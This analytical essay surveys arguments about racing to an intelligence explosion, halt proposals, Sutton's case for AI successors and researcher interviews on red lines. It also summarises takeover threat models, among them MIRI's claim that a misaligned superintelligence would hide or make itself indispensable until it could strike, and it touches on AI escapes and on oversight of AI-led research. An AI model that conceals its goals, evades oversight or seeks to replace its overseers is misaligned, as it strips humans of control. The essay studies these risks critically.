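Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth s × e, because the team gets its own success instead of a rival's. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, and so they settle on

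s = μ / (e × n)

or on full safety if that number is above 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With three teams it is 67 per cent, and with five it is 80 per cent. Each new team makes the race more dangerous, even though no team is reckless by nature.

The inevitability argument concerns an unusually careful newcomer, so suppose that a third team, which never compromises on safety, joins two racing teams. In the model, with μ and e still at 1, the careful team wins less than 4 per cent of the time. The other two cut their safety slightly, from 0.50 to 0.48, because they have one more rival, and the chance of disaster stays at 50 per cent. If the careful team instead joins a single developer who had no competition, and therefore no reason to hurry, the chance of disaster rises from zero to about 12 per cent.

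In practice, careful teams can help in ways the model leaves out. They may be more capable than everyone else, share safety methods that rivals adopt, or persuade governments to act. Even within the model, additional teams can make the race safer if each team knows its own capability but not the others', and capability matters much more than taking risks. In that case only weak teams take risks, and having more teams makes a weak team less likely to win. So the premise that careful people improve the outcome is sometimes true, but their carefulness alone doesn't make it true.

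A person can also help without trying to win the race. Grace built a slightly richer model in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed. In one of her examples, the rival puts everything into speed, AI that escapes control has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, and half of any safety work also protects the rival. The careful side still does best by putting everything into safety, even though it then has no chance of finishing first, because making the likely winner safer is worth more than a chance of winning unsafely. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports serious efforts at restraint but opposes giving up technical safety research to pursue them. A person can work on both restraint and safety research without helping to make AI more capable.

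People who defend the remaining premise, that joining does not speed things up, usually say that somebody else would have taken the job. That may be true of many jobs. But if the replacement would have worked just as fast, the person who joined improved the outcome only if they worked more carefully or used the position to change what the company does. People who join because they expect to be exceptionally useful can't easily claim that they add nothing to the company's speed.

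A whole company has an even harder time justifying its part in the race, since it attracts investment and gives its competitors another rival to worry about. Mowshowitz made this objection to Anthropic's "race to the top".

Grace also doubts that the values of the people in the room matter much if superhuman systems will pursue their own goals whoever switches them on. She would still give up a lot to be in the room to try. Her hesitation seems right, because the inevitability argument may justify taking part for people in some positions. Anyone who relies on it should explain what they personally will do differently and what would make them leave.

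### Forecasts that start races

Some forecasts help bring about the events they predict. If enough depositors withdraw their money because they expect a bank to fail, the bank fails. Similarly, people who publicly predict an intelligence explosion might cause one by persuading companies and governments to race for it. The inevitability argument assumes instead that forecasters cannot affect the events they predict.

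Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) is the usual example of treating an expected intelligence explosion as a reason to pursue one. Aschenbrenner, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, predicts in this series of essays that superintelligence will arrive before the end of the decade. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that whoever gets it first will have a decisive military advantage. He compares this to the Gulf War, in which a coalition with technology 20 or 30 years ahead of Iraq's won a ground war in 100 hours.

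Aschenbrenner presents the race as a way to achieve safety. He thinks a country with a two-year lead could, without losing that lead, stop for six months during an intelligence explosion to check that its systems were safe, but a country with a two-month lead could not. He calls the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful" because countries would be too tempted to break out of it and race ahead. He concludes that the United States must lead.

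He expects an intelligence explosion and argues for reaching it first, though he dreads parts of it. In the final chapter, *V. Parting Thoughts*, he describes the burden of what he foresees and writes, "I would not choose this." His commitment comes from his views about the Chinese government and treaties, and his forecast alone would not have produced it.

*Against Aschenbrenner* objects that by presenting AI as a matter of national security, he makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. The essay relies on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who studied how great powers dealt with threats to all of humanity in the twentieth century. Sears found that they failed when they came to see the threat as one nation's security problem instead of everybody's.

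In the racing model, a forecast of this kind affects the race by raising enmity, e. If governments believe that coming second means permanent subjugation, e moves towards 1. With two teams and μ at 1, raising e from 0.5 to 1 increases the chance of disaster from zero to 50 per cent, although the technology has not changed. Better information can also increase the danger. If both teams know exactly how capable the other is, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because the runner-up can see how close it is and the leader has to respond.

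Aschenbrenner answers that the Chinese government will notice AI progress for itself once AI revenues soar and companies build enormous data centres, whatever anybody writes. If so, his essays changed only how prepared the United States would be. The disagreement is about what would have happened without them, and there is hardly any evidence on that. *How did Leopold do?* (2026), a review carried out largely by an AI model, checked his predictions in March and found that his clearest miss was on revenue. He had expected a company to reach 100 billion dollars a year by the middle of 2026, and the best figure at the time of the review was 60 billion. But even a correct prediction of a race would not show whether he had foreseen it or helped to start it.

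Aschenbrenner's choice of epigraph shows how hard it is to separate expecting an intelligence explosion from pursuing one. His closing chapter opens with the physicist James Chadwick recalling that he realised in 1941 that a nuclear bomb was "inevitable", since some country would build one sooner or later. Aschenbrenner notes that Chadwick wrote the British report that finally spurred the Manhattan Project into action. The United States acted on the forecast and built the first bomb, while Germany, the rival it feared, never came close.

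Mark Beall suggests a way to take the military worry seriously without concluding that a country should pursue an intelligence explosion. In his talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, he distinguishes the competition with China for economic and military power from a race towards superintelligence, which he describes as humanity racing against its own creations. He says the United States should try to win the competition with China without setting off a disaster in the race towards superintelligence. This is hard because much of the same research serves both, but a government could at least compete to use AI more widely without competing to be the first to let AI improve itself.

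The worry about self-fulfilling forecasts also applies to people who want to slow AI development. Bostrom warns that a campaign for a pause might draw attention to AI's strategic importance and so intensify the competition. But a warning can also lead people to prevent what it predicts. So the risk of a self-fulfilling forecast is a poor reason to keep quiet about an explosion, and a better reason to say which parts of a forecast depend on people's choices and to avoid the word "inevitable" for anything governments could still decide against.

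### Successors

A few people think that an intelligence explosion would be good even if machines took humanity's place. The best known is Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, the method by which AI systems learn from rewards, and a winner of the Turing Award. He set out his reasoning in a 2025 interview with Patel:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree about how the world should be run.
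2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power.
5. So AI systems, or people whom AI has enhanced, will inevitably succeed humanity as it is now.

All of this is forecast, and parts of it are doubtful. The lack of a world government does not prevent agreement, as the near-absence of human cloning shows. Power also does not reliably go to the most intelligent, since scientists do not run most countries. Sutton says in the interview that most people have no influence over who controls nuclear weapons, which suggests that power depends heavily on institutions.

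Sutton gives separate reasons to welcome the minds that people design. He asks his audience to take the universe's point of view instead of the human one, and divides its history into four great stages: dust, stars, life and, now, things that intelligent beings design. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, he says, but people will understand the minds they design and so can improve them. He thinks humanity should be proud of producing such minds and can choose to see them as its offspring. The abstract of his talk *The future of AI* proposes greeting the change "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

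He has also warned against keeping AI agents in an inferior position, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports a speech in which he blamed public fear of AI partly on politics and recommended "decentralized cooperation" instead of a common purpose for everyone.

His case has some force. Many people accept that their descendants will differ from them and will not share all their opinions, and it is hard to say why a mind should matter less because somebody designed it. Bostrom's 2003 definition of existential risk also leaves room for the idea. It covers outcomes that would destroy "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently ruin its potential, and a flourishing civilisation of machines from Earth could count as such life even with no humans in it.

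The main objection is that intelligence does not make successors good. Patel told Sutton that he agreed with all four claims and their implications but declined to celebrate. He said that if people learned the next generation would be Nazis, they would worry about handing over power, even though Nazis were human. So calling AI systems humanity's children does not settle whether to welcome them. Yudkowsky gave up his early faith in superintelligence for much the same reason.

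Patel proposed treating AI as good parents treat children, by giving it sound values, such as honesty and a refusal to do harm, but not planning its life in detail. Sutton asked in reply whether there are any values everyone agrees on. There probably are not, but people who disagree about a great deal still agree that some futures are terrible, and that is enough agreement for them to want some say over which successors come to exist. It is also unclear whether the successors would have any experiences. If they had none, a universe full of them might contain a great deal of intelligence but nobody for whom anything went well.

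Sutton accepts that succession could turn out well or badly. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, Mowshowitz notes approvingly that Sutton repeatedly says people should choose carefully which future they steer towards. But granting this means his view no longer favours speed. Someone who cares about how good a machine civilisation would be over billions of years should gladly wait a few decades to improve its values, for the reason Bostrom gave in *Astronomical Waste*. The claim that succession is inevitable also gives nobody a reason to work for it.

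Sutton also told Patel that change should be voluntary and that nobody should impose it on others. If a few companies started an intelligence explosion that ended with machines replacing everybody else, that would violate his principle unless the people replaced had agreed to it.

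## Who expects an intelligence explosion and refuses to pursue one, and why?

Several people who take an intelligence explosion most seriously want nobody to start one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who once worked to bring one about as fast as possible, now campaigns for a worldwide halt. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, wants governments to regulate AI much more strictly. Others would build a different kind of machine, and some are preparing for an explosion but haven't decided whether to welcome it.

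Hardly any of the people who expect an intelligence explosion but refuse to pursue one rule it out forever. More often they want to wait until somebody meets a condition, such as showing that people can control the result. Others would accept extremely capable AI if companies built it differently or kept people in charge of the process. Those who want to wait have to answer for the people who die in the meantime, and those who want a different approach have to show that it works and that competitors will adopt it too.

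### The case for a halt

Yudkowsky still expected an intelligence explosion after he gave up pursuing one. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) he asked how much a mind gains by using its abilities to improve itself, which is roughly what r now measures. Nine years later he seemed to despair. According to Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, he announced a new strategy for his organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), on 1 April 2022, called "death with dignity". It was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, but he wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem (how to give AI the goals its makers intend) "or even try very hard".

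I. J. Good had ended up somewhere similar in 1998 and offered no advice. Yudkowsky started a campaign. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues roughly as follows:

1. Developers grow modern AI systems instead of designing them. They adjust billions of numbers until the system behaves well, and nobody can read its goals off the numbers.
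2. Good behaviour in training does not guarantee the intended goals. Evolution rewarded people who sought out energy-rich food, and their descendants invented sweeteners with no energy in them.
3. A superintelligence with goals different from ours could pursue almost any of them better with the matter and energy that people live on, and without people who might switch it off.
4. It would win. In MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats*, the institute predicts that such a system would make itself "indispensable or undetectable" until it could strike decisively.
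5. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but the first failure with a superintelligence would leave nobody to learn from it.
6. So nobody should build one with present methods.

The title leaves out the last condition, which a LessWrong *Book Review* restores by adding "under anything like present conditions using anything close to current techniques". The reviewer accepts this version of the claim after adding "probably" before "dies".

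None of the six steps involves an intelligence explosion. By this reasoning, a superintelligence that human researchers took fifty years to build would be just as dangerous, so Yudkowsky and Soares could be wrong about r and still refuse. An explosion would shorten the time between a system that people can correct and one that they cannot.

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review, objects that the book offers thought experiments instead of evidence and builds its conclusion into its definition of intelligence. The second objection is partly right. If intelligence means skill at steering events towards a goal, as Yudkowsky has understood it since 2002, then a superintelligence wins at step 4 by definition. But whether companies can build anything that steers so well is a factual question. Step 3 looks weaker. It holds for goals with no natural stopping point,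 because more resources always help achieve them. It is less clear for a system with modest goals, or with mixed goals that include some concern for people, and nobody knows which kind of goals today's training would give a superintelligence.

Yudkowsky told the New York Times that he would call the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* a success if it helped bring about an effective treaty shutting AI down. The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn* quotes him as calling anything less "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death".

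Even so, he and Soares are saying "not yet". On the book's website, in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, they write that eighty years without superintelligence "might well be enough". Most people alive today would be dead by then. The claim that launching now would kill everybody does not justify waiting that long for their sake. In the earlier example from Nick Bostrom's model, the risk of launching today was 50 per cent and fell by a tenth of its value every year. Raising the initial risk to 99 per cent moves the best launch date for people alive today only from a little over nine years away to about sixteen. If that risk falls by only 2 per cent of its value a year, the best date is about thirty years away.

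So the length of the wait depends more on how quickly research reduces the danger than on how dangerous a launch would be today. MIRI is pessimistic about the research too, and does not think even a well-funded crash programme would correctly identify adequate solutions to the alignment problem. It may be right, but there is little evidence about how fast alignment research would go if researchers had decades and were not racing.

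### Who would enforce it?

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares propose to outlaw publishing research on more efficient AI methods and owning more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. On the website they add that if a country is determined to press ahead, treaty members may have to use military force. They cite as precedents the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and the limited American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025.

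They expect little need for force, because they think any leader who understood the threat would want to sign the treaty. They say that people who imagine a country breaking it are imagining a leader who sees a 95 per cent chance of great power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. They concede that such a leader might gamble, but argue that the real odds amount to suicide and that even North Korea has not used its nuclear weapons.

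But the leader they describe holds views close to those of the people warning the world about AI. Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. In Katja Grace's simple game, two players who both believe a figure like that will each build regardless of what the other does. Leaders will keep the treaty without threats only if they are close to certain of disaster, and most of the people now advising them are not.

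The nuclear precedent also supports Yudkowsky and Soares less than they suggest. People have gone eighty years without a nuclear war, but several countries built the bomb in that time. That counts as success for a weapon whose owners can choose not to use it, but by their reasoning even one builder of superintelligence would be too many. Monitoring would also get harder every year if software kept improving, because fewer chips could do the same work. Banning research publications would slow those improvements but considerably hinder ordinary science.

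It is also unclear who would oversee the enforcers. A body that monitors every large stock of chips and can call in air strikes would be extremely powerful, and its strongest members would know best how to cheat. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) warn of "human takeover", in which whoever controls superintelligence seizes power for good. To prevent it, they want data centres and chip production spread across democratic countries, and access to the best AI open to many parties. A treaty that gathers chips under one authority would work against this.

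Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that nobody gains power from a machine that kills its owner, so the enforcers would have no motive to cheat. But this answer, like their plan for enforcement, depends on the danger being nearly certain. If the danger is only 10 or 20 per cent, the enforcers have a motive to cheat and every other country has a motive to break the treaty.

### Hinton's steering wheel

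Hinton makes a weaker forecast and asks for less. Chan and colleagues, including Hinton, call an intelligence explosion far from certain. They also warn that once one begins, "the window for action may close", as Olson (2026) reported in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*.

*'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) retells Hinton's example of an AI asked to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that the best way is to get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that its makers wanted less carbon dioxide so that people could live better. But Hinton doesn't think greater intelligence makes a system safer on its own. He says today's systems mainly pursue whatever goal people give them, and a much smarter system might take control simply as a way to get things done. Yudkowsky and Soares would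 add that a machine can know exactly what its makers meant without caring about it.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang says that all of Hinton's predictions have been wrong and that the figure of 10 to 20 per cent is "not grounded on science". *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports Hinton's reply that he was pointing to a serious risk, not making a specific prediction. A 10 per cent chance of a crash would be enough to keep most people off a bus.

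Huang is right that nobody measured this number, but that matters less than he implies, since even a 2 or 3 per cent risk would justify most of what Hinton wants. The bus comparison is weaker, because somebody who refuses a bus can take the next one, whereas a person with a fatal illness might accept a 10 per cent risk for a cure. It also assumes that people can avoid the risk by refusing to board, but AI exposes everyone to it, including people who were never offered a choice.

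Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) reports an interview of 6 October in which Hinton, one of the best-known critics of the AI race, said that AI cannot stop and should not, because it is already too valuable in science, medicine and education. He already uses AI for research on algorithms himself. He described testing a thirty-year-old idea for an algorithm with GPT, which designed and ran the experiments within minutes instead of about a week.

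He would make companies prove a system is safe before they release it, as drug makers must, and have independent evaluators check the proof. He thinks governments may have only a year or two to set this up. He compares regulation to a car's steering wheel, not its brakes, and thinks the companies' own calls for a slowdown are better than nothing but not enough. Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a 'Corrupt, Senile Felon'* quotes his remark that the oil and asbestos companies would also have liked to regulate themselves. In October, he, Yoshua Bengio and about 400 other scientists called for a worldwide authority that would write rules for containing AI models with hacking skills and keep a list of escapes, according to Constantin.

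Requiring approval before release, as with drugs, would do little about an intelligence explosion. The loop of AI speeding up AI research runs inside a company, on unreleased models, so most of the acceleration would happen before the approval. To address this, regulators would have to inspect systems before a company uses them for AI research.

In the long run, Hinton wants superintelligence to care about people. He has said that there is no chance of stopping AI development and that "the only hope" is to work out how to make a superintelligence benevolent (One Decision, *The AI threat no one knows how to stop*). His model is a mother, who is far more capable than her baby and still wants to protect it. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) points out that nobody knows a reliable way to do this. Recursive self-improvement makes it harder, because a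 caring machine would have to pass its care on to every successor, and small errors could add up over many generations.

Hinton sounds torn about AI. Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI”* reports him saying that it could bring a wonderful future, but also that people might have been better off never developing it. He expects an accident on the scale of Chernobyl by the end of next year, such as an AI attack that blacks out a power grid, and thinks it may finally make people pay attention.

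### An AI that only answers questions

Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who signed the October letter with Hinton, is the clearest example of "not this way". He blames the danger on agency, meaning that a system has goals and acts to achieve them. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build a non-agentic system he calls Scientist AI. One part would propose theories to explain observations. Another would use those theories to answer questions and estimate how likely each answer is to be true. The system would have no goals beyond giving accurate answers and would take no actions of its own.

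He proposes three uses for it. It could help scientists with their research. It could act as a guardrail on other companies' AI agents by estimating the probability that an action would cause harm and blocking the action if it is too high. And it could help people work out how to build more intelligent systems, including superintelligent ones, without handing that job to agents.

The last use means that Bengio has not refused the loop altogether. He would let AI help design better AI, provided the AI that helps has no goals. In 2010 David Chalmers considered something similar, an AI that answers questions or carries out set tasks but "lacks goals of its own". He thought it might pose fewer risks in the hands of a responsible controller, but that it might not be feasible and that any intelligence explosion involving such systems would be limited.

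Non-agentic AI would prevent an intelligence explosion that starts with an AI system's own motives, the kind Steve Omohundro and Bostrom worried about, but people could still use it to start one. A company could ask the system which change to its training code would help most, make the change, and ask again. If a short program did the asking, the program and the system together would amount to an agent. Bengio's design therefore needs rules about how people use it, and a system that never acts will probably earn less than rivals that act. Chalmers expected financial, intellectual or military competition to push developers into ignoring constraints of this kind.

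### Nobody asked

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of powerful technology. He agrees that superintelligence is dangerous and objects that a few companies are deciding for everybody. In September 2026, after looking at Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude now leads, he told the Associated Press that completing that trend is "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity" and added, "yes, they're doing it". Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) also reports the view of John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, who said that for years researchers have used each generation of models to help make the next. Thickstun thinks experiments in letting AI train and improve AI have so far brought minor improvements and not big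 creative leaps, while Aguirre thinks the companies are now much closer to such leaps.

In his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre proposes to ban systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. The ban would cover an AI that designs its own successor without people. Tools that lack at least one of the three traits would remain legal, such as a program that predicts protein shapes, which can be highly intelligent without being general or autonomous. He would enforce the ban with limits on computing power and strict legal liability for developers.

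The institute put the objection about consent into a public text, the Statement on Superintelligence, released on 22 October 2025. The signatories want to prohibit work on superintelligence until a wide consensus of scientists holds that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public firmly supports building it. The first signatories included Hinton, Bengio, the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a former chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, the political strategist Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser (Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The statement later had more than 50,000 signatures, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

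The signatories disagreed about what they were signing. Russell called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban, not a temporary pause. The actor Stephen Fry thinks superintelligence is "a frontier too far", and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls building it immoral and "completely unnecessary", which comes close to saying it should never be built. Bengio, however, writes about what people must do "to safely advance toward superintelligence".

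Because of the text's conditions, someone who expects scientists to agree soon can read it as a safety rule, while someone who thinks they never will can read it as a permanent ban. This ambiguity helped the institute gather an unusually broad coalition, but it would cause trouble for a legislature writing a law, which would have to specify whose consensus counts and whether the public means one country or the world.

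A prohibition would also have to say where superintelligence begins. Hardin's press release uses the term for AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, while Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence*, which attacks the Statement, takes it to mean "essentially all" of them. A developer could meet the first definition well before the second. More importantly for an intelligence explosion, the signatories ask for a prohibition on superintelligence itself and do not mention the loop of AI improving AI that might lead to it. If that loop is fast, a company could legally automate its research and find a few months later that it had built superintelligence.

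One weakness of the argument from consent is that nobody has asked the sick and the old whether they agree to a halt either. A ban on superintelligence would bind them as firmly as a launch would bind everyone else. The difference is that a government can lift a ban, while perhaps nobody could undo a launch. Still, people who rely on consent can't treat the status quo as something everyone chose.

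Several signatories want AI tools that cure diseases, and they deny that cures require superintelligence. If they are right, the deaths caused by a halt would be only those that superintelligence could prevent and specialised tools could not. Nobody knows how many that is. Treating ageing may require the sort of broad scientific insight that no narrow tool will supply, or many smaller discoveries may be enough.

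The other standard reply is that a country that holds back will lose to one that doesn't. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that safety rules without international agreement could simply help whichever countries ignore them. Aguirre answers in the subtitle of his study *Control Inversion* that superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it". If nobody can control such a system, the first country to build it wins nothing, and a two-year lead only means losing control sooner. This argument is persuasive for superintelligence but much less so for the systems just below it, which could be very useful to an army or an intelligence agency while remaining under human control. Mark Beall, who distinguishes competition with China from the race to superintelligence, also signed the Statement.

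### Refusing only the last step

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional and now works at OpenAI, refuses something much narrower. He accepts weak recursion, where people stay in charge, but opposes strong recursion, where AI would develop its successors by itself. He writes that letting AI control that work with little or no practical human oversight would be "a bad idea", and he supports laws to prevent it worldwide. He says no amount of technological progress is worth giving up practical human control over AI companies.

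Ball, who works at OpenAI, gives no time or condition at which people should hand over control. Yudkowsky and Soares, who campaign for a treaty, might accept superintelligence after eighty years of research, so on this point Ball's position is closer to a permanent refusal than theirs.

He opposes banning weak recursion, partly because of the harm a ban would do. The biology skills that make a model dangerous are also needed to develop new medicines. The holes an AI finds in software were already there, and hostile governments may already know about them. A ban would also slow America's economic growth and set it back in its competition with other countries. He fears that AI safety will follow the same path as the climate movement, which he thinks moved from opposing carbon emissions to opposing energy use in general.

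His best argument is that a ban on using AI to improve AI would make safety work far harder, because every leading company relies on AI to monitor other AI, tighten security and help with alignment research. MIRI disagrees because it considers plans to align superintelligence with the help of weaker AI unsound. Who is right may depend on the task. Watching millions of actions for signs of trouble requires AI, and people can check a sample of the results. An AI's judgment about whether a new alignment method will still work on a much more intelligent system is harder to check, and a mistake there would do more harm.

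Ball says that weak recursion could make top systems more dangerous within about a year, so he wants outside evaluators working inside the largest companies' development teams. He also wants those companies to disclose worrying incidents, keep strict security, and let auditors check whether they follow their own safety rules.

Ball's position is hard to apply because the line between weak and strong recursion is hard to locate. A company is unlikely to announce that it has moved from one to the other. Claude's share of Anthropic's research can keep growing while people supervise all of it, and on paper a supervisor who approves everything looks much the same as one who makes the decisions. Embedded evaluators could help if they recorded how often people reject or redirect the AI's proposals. Without some such measure, a company could cross into strong recursion and sincerely believe for some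 time that it hadn't.

### Getting ready without taking sides

Chalmers thinks people should take an intelligence explosion very seriously, and in 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhere over one-half. But he wrote that he would not try to settle whether an explosion would be good or bad, partly because an outcome can be good for a particular person and the people they care about, or good from a neutral standpoint. Ending disease and poverty would be good in both senses. Machines replacing people altogether would plausibly be bad for us, yet he thought there was a case that it would be good from the neutral standpoint, at least for someone who thinks more intelligent and complex lives are more valuable. He added that people do not know what the world would be like afterwards, and might not know how to value it even if they did.

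The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse, both of Forethought, are also undecided, though they are much more confident that an explosion is coming. They expect AI to drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They estimate that AI models become about ten times cheaper to run each year at a given level of ability, while the computing power available to run them grows about 2.5-fold, so the number of AI workers that companies can run grows about 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. Once AI research effort roughly equals human research effort, almost all further growth comes from AI.

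To show what this would mean, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the years from 1925 to 2025 compressed into a decade, with technology advancing ten times as fast while people think, argue and hold elections at their usual pace. In this scenario, the United States launches the Manhattan Project in October 1926 and drops the first bomb on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and John F. Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

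They say an intelligence explosion would force people to make hard decisions very fast, so people should prepare now. They do not claim that it will be a disaster, or that progress at this speed would be worse than ordinary progress. They point out that the last century was violent, and the world still came out richer, freer and more knowledgeable.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons not to wait for an aligned superintelligence to handle the preparations, even if it could do so better. A group could use less capable AI to seize power before any superintelligence existed. Treaties and elections take years, however good the advice. Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed fifth of the power and resources to a one-in-five chance of having everything, but once one of them has won, it has no reason to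 share.

Their list of preparations also includes a conditional form of refusal. They suggest that AI researchers form a "union of concerned computer scientists", whose members would decline to work for companies or governments that cross agreed red lines. Researchers would have to do this soon, because they lose most of their influence once AI can do their jobs. Another preparation is to agree in advance on a sign that an explosion has started, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers, because otherwise each step may look too small to justify a response.

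Campaigners for a halt fairly object that preparing for an intelligence explosion can turn into accepting it, and that preparation uses limited money and attention. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, a piece for the Future of Life Institute, insists that crossing the threshold "is not inevitable". MacAskill and Moorhouse do want to slow an explosion down if they can. They first suggest that a leading country or alliance build a large enough lead to go slowly at the dangerous moment, and promise its rivals a share of the benefits. They admit that making the promise credible would be very hard, and a lead that size would itself concentrate power. They also suggest a set of safety rules, which would probably need international agreement.

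Their third suggestion is to start the explosion earlier. If researchers improve algorithms faster now, AI will have fewer improvements left to find when it takes over the research, so the software loop will run out sooner and its fastest period will be less extreme. This might work if software has a ceiling and people can get a good part of the way there by themselves. But faster work on algorithms also means AI can take over sooner, which leaves less time for the treaties, institutions and safety research on their list. Anyone who acted on this suggestion would be working to bring about an intelligence explosion sooner, to make it gentler.

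## What do researchers and the public expect, and what do they want?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Hinton take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously without wanting one, but two people's views don't show how common this position is. Interviews and surveys give a partial answer. Most cover what people expect or fear from AI, and only a few cover what they want.

### Twenty-five researchers

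Field and colleagues studied the subject most directly. In August and September 2025 they interviewed 25 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and five worked at other companies or non-profits.

The interviewers asked 25 participants whether they expected an intelligence explosion and whether they doubted any part of it. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively, but 16 gave technical reasons to doubt that growth would be explosive. Eleven mentioned limited computing power and five mentioned data. Fifteen separated carrying out research from deciding what to research, and often expected the second to be harder for AI. One PhD student doubted that current language models could produce ideas that change the field, partly because nobody can recognise such ideas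 in advance. Most participants therefore thought an explosion possible, but far fewer were confident of one.

They agreed much more about the risks. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eighteen said that it would amplify the other risks, and 17 worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Since 16 doubted explosive growth, at least 11 must have both doubted it and feared automation. It is reasonable to hold both views, because automated research could do harm without causing explosive growth.

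Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvements. Academics were more divided, and several expected obstacles that only new ideas would remove. Participants offered competing explanations for the difference. Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections turn out to be wrong, and that their leaders encouraged them to discuss the subject. A PhD student said that academics who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics replied that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they need to impress investors. Company researchers themselves mentioned that people who already believe in rapid progress tend to leave universities for companies.

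The interviews cannot show which explanation is right. Anthropic has since reported that Claude led 26 per cent of its research and development by August 2026, which supports the company researchers on the narrower point. It is not yet clear whether automated research leads to an intelligence explosion.

The people who expressed little concern were largely academics, so the researchers closest to the work seem to have been more worried. Working at an AI company is therefore poor evidence that someone wants an intelligence explosion. One professor outside industry predicted that "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means" once people became the bottleneck, and feared that researchers like him would become irrelevant.

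Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, ten thought companies would keep models capable of AI research to themselves, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or the government. The usual reason for secrecy was that a released model would also help competitors. Ten participants pointed out that companies have to choose between using their chips for research and using them to serve customers. Ten participants thought, however, that companies would have to release their models to earn money and keep investors happy.

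### The trouble with red lines

Field and colleagues defined a red line as a limit that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if an AI system crosses it. Participants disagreed about whether red lines are a good idea, and even supporters saw problems.

A threshold has to be precise for anyone to apply it, but a forecaster at a non-profit said that the more concrete a red line is, the "more decoupled it becomes" from the risk that motivates it. A benchmark score, for example, is easy to check but may have little to do with whether an intelligence explosion has begun. A vague line such as "autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger more directly, but inspectors can't measure it.

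Checking compliance is also hard. One company researcher called it "a nightmare to get people to verify that they are adhering to these rules". Ordinary software already improves AI in small ways, for example by making its code run faster, so inspectors would have to decide which improvements count. Some participants thought that enforcement would require authoritarian control or an unjustifiable degree of surveillance.

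Red lines are also hard to time. One that takes effect too early blocks useful work, and one that takes effect too late is useless. A company researcher predicted that any threshold people chose now would look "pretty silly" later, because AI might reach it without much happening. This prediction has some support. If governments in 2025 had drawn a red line at AI writing most of a leading company's code, Anthropic would have crossed it by May 2026, and Chan and colleagues judged that AI was still not speeding up research enough to set off an explosion. But a red line can be useful even if crossing it doesn't start a disaster. This one would have forced a review of Anthropic several months before METR's staff began theirs.

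A former company researcher described a red line as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". The description is fair, since everyone can see when somebody has broken a crude rule.

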